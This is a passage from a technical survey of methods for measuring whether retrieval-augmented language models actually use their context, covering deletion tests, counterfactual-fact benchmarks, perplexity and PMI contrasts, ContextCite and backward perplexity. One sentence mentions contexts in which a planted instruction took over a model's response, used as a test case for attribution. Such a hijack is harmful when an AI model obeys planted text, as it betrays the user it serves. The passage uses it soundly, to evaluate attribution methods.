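Deleting one passage disturbs the prompt much less, because the instruction and the rest of the context stay in place. The method also works for agents that search several times before answering. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a list of ten search results and reruns the agent from that point, keeping the logged earlier steps unchanged.

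If deleting a passage doesn't change the answer, another passage may have contained the same fact. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, tried to rule this out by determining beforehand which parts of a context are necessary. They used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives an average of 16 sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and asks the solver to translate new ones. The examples contain everything a solver needs.

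Their Question Damage Score counts the questions that lose a necessary word when example j goes missing:

D_Q(j) = number of questions that need a word found in example j and in no other example

A question needs a word from the examples if the word occurs in the question or its official answer. In a puzzle on Pali, only the third example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions need that word, so the example scores 2. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example scored above zero. Majmudar and Filatova made two versions of each puzzle, one with the highest-scoring example deleted and one with a random example deleted.

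Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 were told to use only the puzzle and to write "N/A" where it did not contain enough information. They seldom abstained. After the targeted deletion, GPT-5.4 abstained on none of the puzzles it had answered in the original version, Gemini on two and Claude on eleven. Claude also abstained on ten more puzzles after the random deletion, so its abstentions hardly depended on whether the missing example mattered.

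Average scores fell only a little after the targeted deletion, from 42.5% to 40.6% for GPT-5.4, from 31.3% to 29.3% for Claude and from 73.0% to 66.2% for Gemini. These averages are a weak measure of the deletion's effect, because one deletion damages only a few of a puzzle's questions and the average includes all the others.

Majmudar and Filatova therefore looked at individual puzzles. They had Gemini judge whether each shortened puzzle was still solvable, then compared these judgments with its scores. In 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as high on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90% after the deletion.

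Majmudar and Filatova suggest that Gemini may have seen these published puzzles in training or inferred the missing forms from patterns in the language. Both explanations are plausible, but the 21 cases are weaker evidence than they look. Fourteen are ties, which Majmudar and Filatova treat as a sign that the outputs were identical, but Gemini could also have got the damaged questions wrong both times. The other seven are improvements, and some are probably due to chance because each model solved each version only once. A solver can also sometimes build a missing word from parts that recur in other examples, which a count of whole words doesn't detect. The finding that models rarely abstain is better supported.

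### Contradicting what the generator remembers

Altering a fact in the passage can separate the model's memory from the context more clearly, because the two then support different answers. *FIDES* (2026) points out that a poor retriever can't affect the result, since the evaluator supplies the passage.

#### NQ-Swap

The test set NQ-Swap uses a method from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021). The method takes questions from Natural Questions whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaces every mention of the answer in the passage with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. A model given this passage and asked whom the US fought in the First World War still answered "Germany".

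Longpre and colleagues sorted the answers into original, substitute and other, and summarised them with the memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

T5, a generator trained on Natural Questions, rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version trained on news questions did so in up to 75%. On questions like those in its training data, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest T5 to at least 50% for the largest.

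The ratio leaves out every answer in the "other" group. If a generator gives the original answer 10 times, the substitute 30 times and something else 60 times, its ratio is a fairly good 25%, although it followed the passage in only 30 of 100 cases. A low ratio can also mean that the generator never knew the original answer, which *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) identifies as a blind spot. Longpre and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unaltered passage, but this doesn't rule out the problem because the model could have read those answers in the passage.

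Training had a large effect on the ratio. It fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on questions from the training set when Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training data. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports a ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions for a different system, which was trained with several passages per question. The high figures for T5 are therefore not typical of generators.

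#### ConflictQA

A swapped name often leaves the rest of the passage pointing to the original answer. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the altered passage makes London the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.", which is a reasonable response to such a passage. To avoid this problem, Xie and colleagues wrote whole new passages for their own test set, ConflictQA:

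1. Ask the model the question without context, and have it write a passage that supports its answer.
2. Choose a different answer of the same type, or reverse a yes-or-no answer.
3. Have ChatGPT write a coherent passage in support of the new answer.
4. Use a separate classifier to check that each passage supports its answer, and discard the question if either fails.
5. Give the model its own passage as context, and discard the question if its answer changes.

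The model then chooses between its original answer, the new answer and "uncertain". Step 5 removes answers in which the model had low confidence.

On questions about well-known and obscure entities, models had mostly resisted swapped names but followed coherent passages. When the context held only two passages, both contradicting the model's own answer, the memorization ratio of the eight models ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%. With one passage for each side, it ranged from 43.0% to 65.4%. Passage order also strongly affected some models. Llama 2 7B's ratio was 33.3% when the passage supporting its own answer came first and 82.8% when that passage came second.

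### DRUID and ACU

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object that such passages differ from those a search returns. Their dataset, DRUID, pairs 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed with 5,490 pieces of evidence, mostly from web searches. Annotators judged whether each piece supports or refutes its claim. About half had no clear stance or too little information to settle the claim, and synthetic tests usually leave out such evidence.

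They also proposed a new measure, accumulated context usage (ACU). The model judges a claim q as True, False or None, first alone and then with the evidence c. For each verdict t, ACU takes the change in its probability as a share of the largest change possible in that direction:

Δ(t) = [P(t | q, c) − P(t | q)] / [1 − P(t | q)] if the probability rises

Δ(t) = [P(t | q, c) − P(t | q)] / P(t | q) if it falls

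ACU = [Δ(verdict the evidence calls for) − Δ(second verdict) − Δ(third verdict)] / 3

ACU runs from −1 to 1. For example, if the claim is that the Halden bridge dates from the 1920s and the evidence gives the date as 1911, the right verdict is False. When the evidence is added, the model's probability of False rises from 0.2 to 0.8, True falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and None falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The scaled changes are 0.75, −0.80 and −0.67, so ACU is (0.75 + 0.80 + 0.67)/3, or 0.74. A negative score means that the model moved away from the evidence, which Hagström and colleagues call context repulsion.

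ACU was measured for Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B on DRUID and on two synthetic sets, ConflictQA and CounterFact, the second of which consists of short statements made from templates. On the synthetic sets, supporting evidence had a strong effect, while refuting evidence often produced repulsion, meaning that the model moved away from the passage. On DRUID, supporting evidence had a weaker effect and repulsion was rare. The synthetic sets therefore exaggerated both effects.

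The evidence that conflicts are rare in real documents is less convincing. The verdict Llama gave without evidence conflicted with 97.4% of the supporting evidence in CounterFact, 71.2% of the refuting evidence in ConflictQA and 58.1% of the supporting evidence in DRUID. The DRUID figure is clearly lower but still a majority. It covers only evidence with a clear stance, so the share across everything a search returns would be lower. It also counts any disagreement with the model's first verdict, however unsure the model was, whereas ConflictQA tries to keep only firm answers.

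DRUID tests verdicts on claims, and it is uncertain whether its findings apply to open questions. Augenstein describes follow-up work in which models tended to rely on the context when verifying claims, where conflicts were common, and relied on memory more often when answering common-sense questions, where conflicts were less common.

### Three regimes

Published results on contradicted facts look inconsistent, since models keep their own answers in some experiments and follow the context in others. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that the experiments put models in three different situations. When a model is given a single document, the quality of the document matters most. When the model has already committed to its own answer, the outcome depends on how well it learned the fact in training. When the prompt names the source to trust, that instruction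 has the most influence.

To test this, Jeripity Venkata gave five models a false one-sentence statement, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer, in per cent. The first two columns of figures cover 450 questions and the last two cover 100.

| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
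|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

After a model had given its own answer, it was less likely to switch to a false one if the question was about a popular subject. Claude adopted the false answer for 95.3% of questions about the least-viewed third of Wikipedia subjects and 71.7% of questions about the most-viewed third.

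The evidence for the three parts of the account is uneven. The claim about document quality relies on comparing earlier papers, because all the false statements in this experiment were of one kind. Xie and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested swapped names and coherent passages on the same models. Wording may explain part of the effect of prior commitment. GPT-5.5 stayed at 98.2% when it was only told what it had said earlier, but fell to 84.0% when the conversation included the real earlier turn. Jeripity Venkata attributes this drop to the structure of the conversation alone, but the version with the real turn also introduced the document with the words "New source disagrees."

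Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) also found in *Task Matters* that instructions have a large effect but don't always work. They told GPT-5.2 to rely on its own knowledge and ignore the passage beside the question. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% when the passage made a plausible contrary claim, and 71.8% when the contrary claim was far-fetched. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with far-fetched claims than with ones that matched its memory. The 100% scores in the column above may therefore hold only for short, plausible statements.

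How often a generator follows its context depends partly on its prompt. A test that uses a stricter instruction than the finished product does can therefore badly overstate how much the product uses its context.

### Why an answer changes

An unchanged answer may mean only that memory and context agree, as in the Berlin example. A changed answer has several possible causes too.

Chance is one reason an answer may change when its context is altered. Before testing altered passages, *In RAG We Trust?* ran the model twice on identical prompts. The two answers matched word for word in only 88.4% of 147 pairs, although the runs produced almost the same number of correct answers (115 and 114). Without this control, an evaluator comparing wording would have mistaken chance differences in more than a tenth of the answers for context use.

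An edit can also disturb the generator even if it contradicts nothing. Longpre and colleagues replaced some answers with an alias, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". At least 15% of the time, T5 then gave neither the original nor the alias. In a sample of 40 such answers, 40% were in fact based on the original and had failed only the exact-match test, but most had other causes.

It therefore helps to record whether the new answer contains the new fact. In the tampering study, a program altered names or numbers or inserted negations in up to three retrieved passages:

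| Passages altered | Correct answers that became wrong | All answers containing the altered value | All answers declining to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

When all three passages were altered, the model lost most of its correct answers but seldom repeated the false value. Instead, it mostly declined to give a definite answer. These refusals count as context use in the causal sense, but they don't show that the original answers came from the passages. The study covers one small model and 37 distinct questions, so its exact rates are weak evidence about other systems.

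The first row comes from 418 runs in which the program found nothing to alter. When it was supposed to change a number in all three passages, it succeeded only 6% of the time. An evaluator who assumed every edit had worked would have taken many unchanged answers as signs that the model ignored its context. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) guards against this by checking that the altered context supports only the new answer and that the original context does not support the new answer. Of 7,276 candidates, 71.0% yielded an edit that passed all the study's checks.

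The most convincing design uses two altered passages with different invented values. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses this design to test a method that stores a document in a small set of extra weights, but it works equally well for a document in the prompt. For example, one passage could date the Halden bridge to 1911 and the other to 1937. If the generator answers "1911" with the first passage and "1937" with the second, memory can't explain the difference, and neither can the instruction, which is the same in both runs. Repeating the test over many facts makes chance an unlikely explanation too.

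Questions about invented facts may differ in difficulty from questions about real ones, which makes results on the two sets hard to compare. *MemoReason* (2026) avoids this problem by producing factual and fictitious documents from the same templates, with the same structure and questions. A generator that reliably follows invented dates may still answer from memory when the date is a famous one. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) therefore measures accuracy on the original document separately from the response to changed evidence.

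### Reading context use from internal activity

Rerunning a generator takes time, so some researchers instead look for signs of context use in the numbers it computes while writing. At each token, every layer of the model produces a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. A final matrix converts the last layer's hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Some directions in a hidden state have almost no effect on those scores, and researchers call them the dark space.

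Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, propose that the dark space helps the model process its context. Their Dark Matter Ratio is the length of the hidden state's dark part divided by the length of the whole hidden state:

Dark Matter Ratio = ‖dark part of h‖ / ‖h‖

A higher ratio is supposed to indicate more reliance on the context. An experiment tested this by shuffling the dark parts among a prompt's tokens in four middle layers and checking which of two answers the model then assigned a higher probability. Before shuffling, Qwen3-8B favored the passage's answer over the remembered one in 88% of NQ-Swap cases. Shuffling the dark parts reduced this to 22%, while shuffling other directions reduced it only to 81%, despite doing similar damage to the model's general performance. On questions about cities with no context, shuffling the dark parts lowered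 accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

This is good evidence that the dark space matters for context use in Qwen. The effect was much smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 83% to 65% on NQ-Swap and only from 96% to 92% on ConflictQA. Using the ratio to measure context use for a single answer needs further evidence. Kuleshova and colleagues combined it with a score for parametric knowledge and tested whether the combination could detect statements that the source doesn't support. It did well, beating an earlier detector based on internal activity by 5 to 8 points on one set of questions, but the labels in that test record whether the source supports a statement, not where the answer came from.

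Internal signals that work for one kind of conflict may also fail for another. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work on attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Some heads seemed to promote the context and others to promote the model's memory, but a slight change in the degree of conflict could make them switch roles.

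## Comparing the answer's probability with and without the context

A forward contrast uses a language model to compute the probability of the generated answer twice, once given the question and the context and once given the question alone. If the answer is much more probable with the context, it probably depends on the context. Because both calculations use the same answer, the evaluator doesn't have to allow for chance differences between answers, as in a test that reruns the generator.

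### The log-ratio

The basic quantity is the difference between two log-probabilities:

forward contrast = ln P(a | q, c) − ln P(a | q)

This is a case of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how strongly two particular events go together. PMI compares the probability of both events with the probability they would have together if they were independent. Here the events are the answer and the context, and every probability is conditional on the question:

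PMI(a; c | q) = ln [ P(a, c | q) / ( P(a | q) × P(c | q) ) ]

The joint probability P(a, c | q) equals P(a | q, c) × P(c | q). Substituting this into the formula cancels P(c | q) and leaves

PMI(a; c | q) = ln [ P(a | q, c) / P(a | q) ]

which is the forward contrast. Because of the cancellation, nobody has to estimate how probable the context itself was.

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the contrast is too, and an evaluator can see which words the context affected. Take the fragment "by Ruth Okoro" again, with the same probabilities as before when the context is present and much lower ones (also chosen for easy arithmetic) when it is absent:

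| Token | With context | Without context | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| by | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.69 |
| Ruth | 1/8 | 1/256 | 3.47 |
| Okoro | 1/4 | 1/256 | 4.16 |
| Whole fragment | 1/64 | 1/262,144 | 8.32 |

The context makes the fragment 4,096 times as probable and lowers its perplexity from 64 to 4. Nearly all of the contrast comes from the name. A contrast of zero means the context did not change the answer's probability, and a negative contrast means the context made the answer less probable.

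Like the noun-overlap score, the contrast doesn't test whether the context supports the answer. Answer C, in which the engineer refused to use granite, would probably score well. The sentence about the Halden bridge makes "1911", "Ruth", "Okoro" and "granite" far more probable, and only "refused" is likely to lower the score.

### CXMI: an average over a test set

*Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Yin and colleagues, 2021) applies an early version of this comparison to systems that read the sentences around the one they are translating. In one example, "The Church is merciful" comes before a sentence that begins with "It". The German for "it" has to be "sie" because the German word for church is feminine, and only the earlier sentence shows that "it" refers to the church. In the notation used so far, q is the sentence to translate, c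 is the neighbouring sentences and a is the translation.

Their measure, conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI), averages the contrast over the N examples in a test set:

CXMI ≈ (1/N) × Σ [ ln P(aᵢ | qᵢ, cᵢ) − ln P(aᵢ | qᵢ) ]

To isolate the effect of the context, Fernandes and colleagues used a single model for both terms, trained to translate with varying numbers of neighbouring sentences, including none. If the terms came from two models, one that reads the context and one that doesn't, the difference between them would also reflect the models' architectures, training and random initialisation.

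The first neighbouring sentence raised CXMI the most. Further ones added little, and on the source-language side they sometimes lowered it. In another experiment, models were trained with random words of the current sentence hidden, which made the neighbouring sentences more useful. These models had a higher CXMI at test time, when no words were hidden. This is fairly good evidence that CXMI responds to context use, but it is a rougher guide to single sentences. Its correlation with whether a model chose the right wording only when it had the context was between 0.21 and 0.37.

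CXMI values from different models are not comparable. *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (Mohammed and Niculae, 2024) compared models with different numbers of parameters, which affects the probabilities they assign, so it relied mainly on the sign of CXMI. CXMI will also be lower for a model that already predicts the translation well from the sentence alone, even if it makes equal use of the context, because the context can improve its predictions less.

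Mohammed and Niculae also replaced the neighbouring sentences with random words, much like a random-document control. A model that read the neighbouring and current sentences as one text translated worse after the swap, and its CXMI was negative. Another model, which processed them separately, translated about equally well with the real sentences or the random words, and its CXMI was low or negative throughout. This second model still had the best BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, in both language pairs. As with the ELI5 system, a good quality score did not mean that the context had been useful.

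CXMI uses the reference translation in the test set, not the model's own output, so it measures how much the context helps a model predict a good answer. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) and *LLM Microscope* (2025) apply the same contrast to the correct answers of question-answering datasets. This is a sensible way to judge whether a retriever found helpful passages. But if the generator gave a different answer, the result is weak evidence of where that answer came from. To measure that, the answer *a* has to be the text the generator wrote.

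### PMI-FAITH: one response at a time

PMI-FAITH, proposed by Nandwani and colleagues, is the log-ratio for a single chatbot response, with the document as c and the conversation so far as q. Both terms include the conversation because many replies make little sense without it. In one example, a reply refers to the film *Home Alone* as "it", which is clear only from the earlier turns. When the conversation was left out of both terms, the metric agreed less well with human judgements of support.

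Nandwani and colleagues also used the contrast to generate text with BART. At each step, BART chose the next token by a weighted combination of the token's ordinary probability and its contrast. When they gave the contrast a small weight and allowed only probable tokens, the responses became more faithful by their metric and stayed just as close to the reference answers. When they put all the weight on the contrast and allowed any token, the output was a string of unrelated names and word fragments.

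A ratio can be large even when both probabilities are tiny. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million is a thousand times as probable but still a poor choice. A high contrast therefore doesn't show that a text is sensible, let alone supported by the context. This matters less for answers that a generator wrote in the ordinary way, since it would seldom choose such tokens.

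### ConSens: a ratio of perplexities

Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *CONSENS*, start from two perplexities of the answer: P_E with an empty context and P_C with the real one. Their score depends only on the ratio R = P_E / P_C:

ConSens = 2 / (1 + e^(−ln R)) − 1 = (R − 1) / (R + 1)

The score lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 if the context makes no difference. Near either end, a large change in the ratio changes the score only slightly. A ratio of 3 gives 0.5, 19 gives 0.9 and 199 gives 0.99, so two answers with scores close to 1 can differ greatly in how much the context affected them. Vankov and colleagues warn that a score twice as high doesn't mean the context had twice the effect.

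Before calculating the perplexities, they discard words that also occur in the question, along with function words such as "a" and "and". These words tend to be about equally predictable with or without the context, so including them would hide its effect.

The paper's worked example asks what David Baker is known for. The answer is that he is a biochemist and computational biologist, and only three of its words are scored. The word columns give each word's perplexity. The last three columns give the score recalculated from those values, the score printed in the paper, and the score the same values would give under the standard definition of perplexity.

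| Context | biochemist | computational | biologist | R | Recalculated | Printed | Standard perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 4,814.38 | 7,117.1 | 1.61 | – | – | – | – |
| Baker designs proteins and predicts their structures | 263.73 | 293.92 | 1.72 | 21.3 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" | 3,098.83 | 14,517.0 | 2.01 | 0.68 | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
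| Baker is an English footballer | 234,191.27 | 61,734.0 | 1.63 | 0.04 | −0.92 | −0.94 | −0.77 |

For the context about proteins, the average word perplexity falls from 3,977.7 to 186.5. R is therefore about 21.3, and the score is 20.3/22.3, or 0.91, which matches the paper. For the other two contexts, the printed word values give scores of −0.19 and −0.92, but the paper reports −0.10 and −0.94. The cause of the mismatch is unclear, but the order of the three contexts is the same with both sets of scores.

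The nonsense sentence is a small random-document control, and its score is fairly close to zero. The footballer context makes "biochemist" almost fifty times less probable than it is with no context. If a generator wrote this answer when given the footballer sentence, it almost certainly got "biochemist" from somewhere else.

#### How one rare word can dominate

ConSens averages perplexities in an unusual way. The perplexity of a single token is 1 divided by its probability. Standard perplexity is the geometric mean of these values, but ConSens takes their arithmetic mean:

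ConSens perplexity = (1/n) × Σ 1 / P(tokenᵢ)

With an arithmetic mean, the least probable words determine almost all of the result. In the table, "biologist" contributes only 1.61 to a sum of about 11,933 when the context is empty. In the row with the nonsense sentence, "biochemist" becomes more probable and "computational" becomes less probable, and the score falls largely because the numbers for "computational" are larger.

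Suppose an answer has three scored words. The context raises the probability of two of them from 1/10 to 1/2, but the third is a rare word with a probability of 1/10,000 either way. The context clearly affected this answer, but the arithmetic means are 3,340 without it and about 3,335 with it, so R is 1.002 and the ConSens score as defined is about 0.001. Under the standard definition, R would be the cube root of 5 × 5 × 1, or 2.92, and the score would be 0.49.

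Another advantage of the standard definition is that ln R exactly equals the forward contrast divided by the number of tokens, so ConSens is PMI per token mapped onto a scale from −1 to 1. With the arithmetic mean, this relationship no longer holds, and ConSens and PMI can even have opposite signs for the same answer.

### Removing one claim or sentence

A contrast with the whole context doesn't show which part of it mattered. Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *SCORE*, address this by removing one claim at a time. Their questions concern natural hazards and infrastructure, and the generator answers from five retrieved abstracts. GPT-4o first turns the abstracts into a list of separate factual claims, C. A scorer then computes its confidence in the answer, defined as the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

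f(a | q, C) = exp( (1/n) × ln P(a | q, C) )

This is simply 1 divided by the standard perplexity. The contribution of claim cᵢ is the drop in confidence when that claim is missing, either in absolute terms or as a share of the original confidence:

Δᵢ = f(a | q, C) − f(a | q, C without cᵢ)

δᵢ = Δᵢ / f(a | q, C)

The score for an answer, called context utilization, is the average of Δᵢ or δᵢ over all the claims. For example, if the answer's perplexity is 4 with every claim present and 5 without one of them, the confidence falls from 0.25 to 0.20, so that claim has a Δ of 0.05 and a δ of 20%.

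For answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, removing a claim lowered confidence by an average of 1.3% to 1.7%. Shomee and colleagues conclude that most retrieved claims contribute constructively, but an average this small is hard to interpret. The generator may have used a few claims heavily and ignored the rest, several claims may have contained much the same information, or the scorer may have assigned the answer a high probability anyway. The average also depends on the retriever. Adding ten irrelevant claims to the context would lower it even if the generator used the relevant ones as before.

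Claims that repeat each other are a particular problem for any method that removes one piece at a time. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random combinations of sentences instead:

1. Make several versions of the context, each with a random selection of its sentences left out.
2. Compute the probability p of the original answer with each version, and convert it to ln(p / (1 − p)), known as the logit, which can take any value from minus to plus infinity.
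3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logit from which sentences are present: logit ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it isn't.
4. Read each weight wᵢ as the effect of sentence i on the answer.

The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it keeps the number of runs low. In one example with a 98-sentence context, 32 versions were enough, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98.

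Suppose two sentences both give the date of the Halden bridge. The logit of the answer is −1 if at least one of them is present, and −6 if both are missing. Removing either sentence alone doesn't change the logit, so a leave-one-out method gives each an effect of zero. Over random versions of the context, the logit averages −1 when the first sentence is present and −3.5 when it is absent, because the second sentence is also missing half the time. Each sentence therefore gets a weight of about 2.5, before LASSO shrinks it. A linear formula can't express that one sentence makes the other redundant, but it does show that both matter.

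Cohen-Wang and colleagues state that their method measures how much a source contributed to the answer, not whether it corroborates the answer. If the generator misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence should still get a high weight. They tested the method on contexts where a planted instruction had taken over the response, and it ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is unusually good evidence because the true cause is known, but it is also an easy case, since few sentences in an ordinary document affect an answer as much as a successful attack does.

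### When the scorer is not the generator

All of these scores require the probability of a fixed text under two or more prompts. An interface that returns probabilities only for the tokens a model has just written is not enough, because the no-context term is the probability of a text that the model might never have written without the context. Shomee and colleagues used other models as scorers because GPT-4o and Gemini did not provide the token probabilities they needed. *PromptNCE* (2026) explores whether a language model can estimate PMI purely from prompts that ask it to state probabilities, which would remove the need for access to token probabilities. Most evaluators of closed models still use an open model as the scorer.

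When a different model scores the answer, the contrast shows that the context makes the answer more probable for the scorer, but it does not prove that the generator used the context. Vankov and colleagues scored answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4o with Llama 3.2 1B, a far smaller model, so a high score may only reflect a gap in Llama's knowledge. They chose a small scorer partly because of evidence that small models tend to follow their context more closely. This makes the score more sensitive to the context, but the scorer a worse stand-in for a large generator.

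The choice of scorer often makes little difference to how well a score separates labelled groups of answers. Nandwani and colleagues tried eight scorers, and the F1 of their verdicts varied by only 0.02. Vankov and colleagues tried four Llama models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen grounded case scores higher than an ungrounded one, stayed between 0.92 and 0.97 in their first two experiments. In the third, which used several retrieved documents, it fell from 0.88 with the smallest model to 0.82 with the largest. The largest model may have been able to produce more of the answers without the documents, though Vankov and colleagues didn't test this.

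Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, used the contrast per token to find unsupported sentences. Across six scorers, none of which had written the answers, the AUC ranged from 0.717 to 0.745. This consistency is encouraging for detecting unsupported text, but it doesn't show that the scorers can tell whether the generator used the source, because the labels, like those in Nandwani and colleagues' test, record whether the source supports the text. Bouke acknowledges that a scorer's dependence on a passage may not match the generator's use of it.

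Scores for individual answers can also differ greatly between scorers. Shomee and colleagues compared context utilization scores from five scorers on the same answers. The scores from Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models were closely correlated (0.79 to 0.87). Those from Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B had almost no correlation with the scores from the other three (−0.10 to 0.06). An evaluator using Gemma would therefore have reached quite different conclusions about which answers relied on their context than one using Llama or Qwen.

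Shomee and colleagues had reason to reject Gemma and Ministral as scorers. Because the claims summarise the abstracts, a scorer should be about as confident in an answer given the claims as it is given the original abstracts. The correlation between the two confidence levels was at least 0.83 for Llama and Qwen, but at most 0.17 for Gemma and Ministral. This check helps detect an erratic scorer, but passing it doesn't show that a scorer depends on the same claims as GPT-4o did.

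A scorer related to the generator may be a better choice. *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that leave-one-out scores from small models correlated highly with those from a larger model in the same family when both scored the larger model's response. This test compares the scorer with the generator, so it is more relevant to context use than any test against labels of support.

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) used various models to trace an AI agent's actions to their sources. Models that reproduced the agent's actions more accurately were not consistently better at the tracing, and two small Granite models beat the agent's own model, Qwen3.5-9B, on one measure. These results don't establish that it hardly matters whether the scoring model matches the agent's, because the study judged the tracing against sources that annotators had marked. A scorer can be good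 at finding the passage that justifies an action without depending on the same passages as the agent.

### When the answer was likely anyway

Using the generator's own probabilities removes the mismatch, but a low contrast remains ambiguous. No probability can exceed 1, so the contrast has an upper limit:

ln P(a | q, c) − ln P(a | q) ≤ −ln P(a | q)

If a generator gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.95 as the capital of Germany before seeing any document, the contrast can't be higher than about 0.05, even if the generator then uses the document. A deletion test has the same problem with remembered facts.

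Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested the effect of memory on context attribution. They trained three open models further on a collection of cybersecurity documents, then asked questions with six passages as context, three from that collection and three from documents kept out of this training. They scored the passages with four attribution methods, including ContextCite, using each model before and after the extra training.

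After training, scores from the three methods that use the answer's log-probability shifted downwards, and the rankings of the passages changed. The similarity between the rankings before and after training was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and two unrelated rankings of six passages would average about 0.33. Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score when the model also knows its content. If the aim is to measure the passage's causal effect, the drop is correct, since the model now depends less on the passage. A low score therefore does not show that the passage was irrelevant.

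They also tried to use the scores to tell the two kinds of passage apart, assuming that removing a passage the model had learned should have less effect. The best result was 52% correct, where guessing gives 50%, so the scores cannot identify which passages a model has seen in training. The result is less conclusive about where the answers came from, because the labels record each passage's origin and not whether the model relied on memory for a particular answer. A passage from outside the training collection could also have had little effect because it didn't help with the question.

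Bouke's results fit the same pattern. The contrast had an AUC of 0.745 on a benchmark of mainly summaries and other texts built from the source, but only 0.603 on a set of short factual answers. Bouke attributes the gap to answers that the scorer could give from memory. The short-answer set also had the longest contexts, and about a quarter of its cases were truncated to fit, so memory may not fully explain the gap.

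A high contrast from the generator's own probabilities is much stronger evidence, because it means the generator would have been very unlikely to write this exact text without the context. But the contrast also depends on the wording. A generator that already knows when a bridge was built may still copy the phrase "from local granite" from the passage, and the contrast for the whole answer will be high even though the date came from memory. Measuring the contrast for the date alone helps if the date was improbable without the context. An evaluator can arrange this by changing the date in the passage and having the generator answer again, which combines the forward contrast with the altered-fact tests. When an existing answer states a well-known fact, the generator's probabilities can't show whether the fact came from the context or from memory.

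## Perplexity of the question given the answer

A scorer can also work in the other direction and compute how probable the question is once it has read the answer. "The Halden bridge was built in 1911 by Ruth Okoro, using granite" gives away most of the question behind it. "It depends on several factors" could answer almost anything. Backward perplexity puts a number on this difference:

backward perplexity = exp( −(1/|q|) × ln P(q | a) )

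Here |q| is the number of tokens in the question. A low value means that the answer makes the question easy to predict.

### Computing the score

1. Put the answer in a prompt that asks for the question. Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues, in *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs*, suggest "Generate a question that would result in the following answer", followed by the answer.
2. Append the real question.
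3. Run the scorer over the whole text and record the probability it assigns to each token of the question.
4. Compute the perplexity of the question from those probabilities.

Despite the instruction, the scorer never writes a question. It only assigns probabilities to the one the user asked.

Step 3 leaves out the prompt and answer tokens because the result would otherwise depend heavily on how predictable the answer is. When Yerram and colleagues rank answers with an ordinary model, they put the phrase "is the answer to" between the answer and the question, and their published algorithm includes this phrase in the scored text. An answer that ends in a list or a line of code could then score worse merely because the phrase is unlikely to follow it.

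Backward perplexities of different questions are not comparable, because a question with a rare name in it is hard to predict whatever the answer says. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Reflection-Tuning*, deal with this by dividing by the perplexity of the question on its own. They call the result r-IFD, for reversed instruction-following difficulty:

r-IFD = perplexity(q | a) / perplexity(q)

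A value of 1 means the answer doesn't help predict the question, and lower values mean it helps more. Li and colleagues use r-IFD to choose a model's training examples, and they compute the scores with that same model.

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) takes a related approach but has a model write the instruction that most likely led to a response. This also works with models that don't provide token probabilities.

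### Similar names for other measurements

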